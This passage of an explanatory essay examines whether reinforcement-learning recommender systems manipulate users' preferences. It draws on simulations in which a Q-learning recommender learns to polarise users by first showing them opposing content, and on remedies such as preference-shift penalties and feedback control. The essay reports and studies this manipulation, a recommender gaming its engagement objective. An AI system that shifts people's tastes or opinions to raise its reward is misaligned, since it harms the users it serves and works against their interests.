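2. With γ at 0.9, two cooking videos score 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.
3. Two true-crime videos score 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.03, so she gets true crime, including a first video that she is less likely to want.

The two plans tie when γ is 0.5. Nobody has to give the system information about people's tastes if, in the training data, people who saw true crime early clicked more later.

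The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that this is already happening on social media. He says that click-maximising algorithms make people more extreme because extreme people are more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked other forum users for evidence, and they produced little. One of them offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so the system shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a side effect. The rise from 40% to 70% in the example could also mean either that the system changed what someone wants or that it introduced her to something she would have liked all along.

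### Two simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a definition that separates Russell's explanation from the simpler one. They compare the real system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in any situation, they say the real system is exploiting "user tampering". A system that shows extreme videos only because people click on them would behave the same way in both worlds.

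The simulation has left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources, and each user gets 30 recommendations. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever she sees an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's articles rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action by trial and error.

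The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out a user's politics. It then spent the second quarter showing left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing articles. It did the reverse to right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked, since it couldn't influence them. Showing the less popular articles first can increase total clicks. If a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles, showing 30 of them brings 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles with a 10% click rate are enough to raise the rate for left-wing articles to 75%, showing those eight and then 22 left-wing ones brings 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

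A cruder strategy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best source, earned a similar reward. This makes the result less alarming in one way, because a company could avoid deliberate polarisation without giving up much. But repeated training still led to the polarising strategy. The researchers had designed their simulated users so that they could be polarised, so the simulation shows that a standard algorithm will learn to polarise users if it can, but not whether real people can be polarised in this way.

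In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect the feed to offer, and whose choices are easier to predict for some tastes than for others. They scored each recommender by the engagement it got. They also estimated how engaging the same items would have been to users with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

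| Value of the items chosen | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the user as she became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| To the user as she started | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| To the user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes toward content they would originally have got nothing from. The short-sighted system shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less far. Setting γ to zero therefore removes the incentive to change people's tastes, but their tastes still change.

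The penalty in the last column, Carroll and colleagues' remedy, gives the system credit for items that the other two versions of the user would also have valued. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, a drop few companies would consider slight. The fairer comparison may be with the short-sighted system, whose engagement is only 8% higher.

No company can observe how a user would otherwise have changed, so the researchers also trained a model to predict this from past choices. The model overestimated how well the unpenalised system would do but still ranked it below the penalised one. This test also used simulated users, and the method depends on a sufficiently accurate account of how people choose.

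Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a similar remedy, which rewards the system according to a fixed model of the user's preferences. They object that if someone becomes interested in politics through a friend, the system will go on treating her as if she hadn't. They suggest instead letting the part of a recommender that represents users look only at the present, and using long-term learning on behalf of others, such as creators.

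### Evidence from live systems

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice. There is still little field evidence. The closest example is the moderation campaign that made a platform more engaging, but in that case people changed their behaviour first and the recommender responded to the change. The paper on the campaign suggests that such campaigns could help platforms identify preferences people already have.

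Field experiments show that feeds can have lasting effects. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes a six-week study of Spotify users in which nudges led people to explore more music. The extra exploration faded, but some change in their listening profiles remained. People who switched to X's ranked feed followed more conservative activists. Neither result shows that the system had learned to cause the change in order to score better on its objective later.

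The incentive exists in Kuaishou's retention system, but the system only sets eight weights on predicted reactions. It could learn that favouring comments today brings people back tomorrow, but a plan to show someone right-wing articles for a week and then left-wing ones would be hard to express in eight numbers. A system that chooses individual videos and optimises for long-term results could carry out such a plan far more easily.

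Kuaishou or a similar company could test for the effect by randomly assigning users to systems trained with different values of γ, where a higher γ gives more weight to long-term rewards. If users' tastes moved further under higher values of γ, and towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, that would be the first good evidence for Russell's claim.

### Recommenders as feedback-control systems

Some researchers now propose designing recommenders to work like a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating without needing to predict the weather. Designers would then rely less on predicting what a recommender will do and more on correcting it as it runs.

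*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a rule for controlling how much exposure creators get. Suppose a platform wants niche creators to get 100,000 impressions by midnight. At noon they should have 50,000 but have only 30,000. The system multiplies the shortfall of 20,000 by a constant, say 0.000005, and adds the result, 0.1, to the score of every niche video. A niche video that scored 0.35 now scores 0.45 and ranks above a mainstream video at 0.40. The bonus disappears when the creators catch up, and the engineers don't need to know why they fell behind.

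Correcting people's opinions is much harder, partly because the designer needs to know which way a recommendation pushes them. In a simple model that De Pasquale and colleagues use, an opinion x between 0 and 1 moves a fraction α of the way towards each item's position r:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr

In a simple model, each person holds a position between 0 and 1, and each item they see moves them a tenth of the way toward the item's position. The feed shows items at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone else. Two people who start at 0.6 and 0.4 reach 0.86 and 0.14 after ten items. If a fifth of the items come from random positions instead, people settle on average near 0.9 and 0.1 rather than at 1 and 0, and engagement falls somewhat.

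In this model, varied content pulls people back towards the middle, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, content from the other side drives them further apart. Each correction by a controller built on the wrong assumption would make polarisation worse. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them.

The same tutorial gives an example in which creators leave if they get too little exposure. There are two groups of 100 users and one of 10. A popular creator is worth 0.9 to each user in the large groups, and a niche creator is worth 0.9 to each user in the small one. If everyone is shown their favourite, the niche creator gets under 5% of impressions and almost certainly quits. The 10 users are then left with the popular creator, who is worth 0.2 to them. One remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum share of impressions, but this also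 promotes a third creator whom hardly anyone wants. Setting each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value her work avoids promoting the unwanted creator.

De Pasquale and colleagues present such guarantees as potentially good for the whole system over time. In this example, they are closer to a transfer from one group of users to another. Showing the niche creator to 20 people in the large group that likes her better would almost certainly keep her on the platform. Those people lose 0.5 each, or 10 in total, while the 10 fans gain 0.7 each, or 7 in total. A designer might reasonably do this anyway, but has to make that choice rather than leave it to the controller.

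Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, go further and treat the user as the thing to be steered. Their main application is education. They write the user's state as x and the recommendations as u, and assume that

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where A describes how the state changes by itself and B what the recommendations add. Suppose a student scores 40 out of 100, forgets 5% of what she knows each week and gains 6 points per exercise. To reach 70 in three weeks, she needs about 2.1 exercises a week. If she does only one in the first week, she is at 44, and the system recalculates that she now needs about 2.6. This method, model predictive control, plans several steps ahead, acts on the first and then plans again from wherever the person has ended up. The student still picks from a list of recommended exercises, so her choices are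 part of the loop.

Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for changing the user, whereas this method aims to change the user. This aim is easier to defend when a student has enrolled in a course and knows the target. The method also needs a new measurement of the student's state at every step, which a weekly quiz can supply. A platform trying to leave people better informed or less hostile would have only occasional surveys to rely on.
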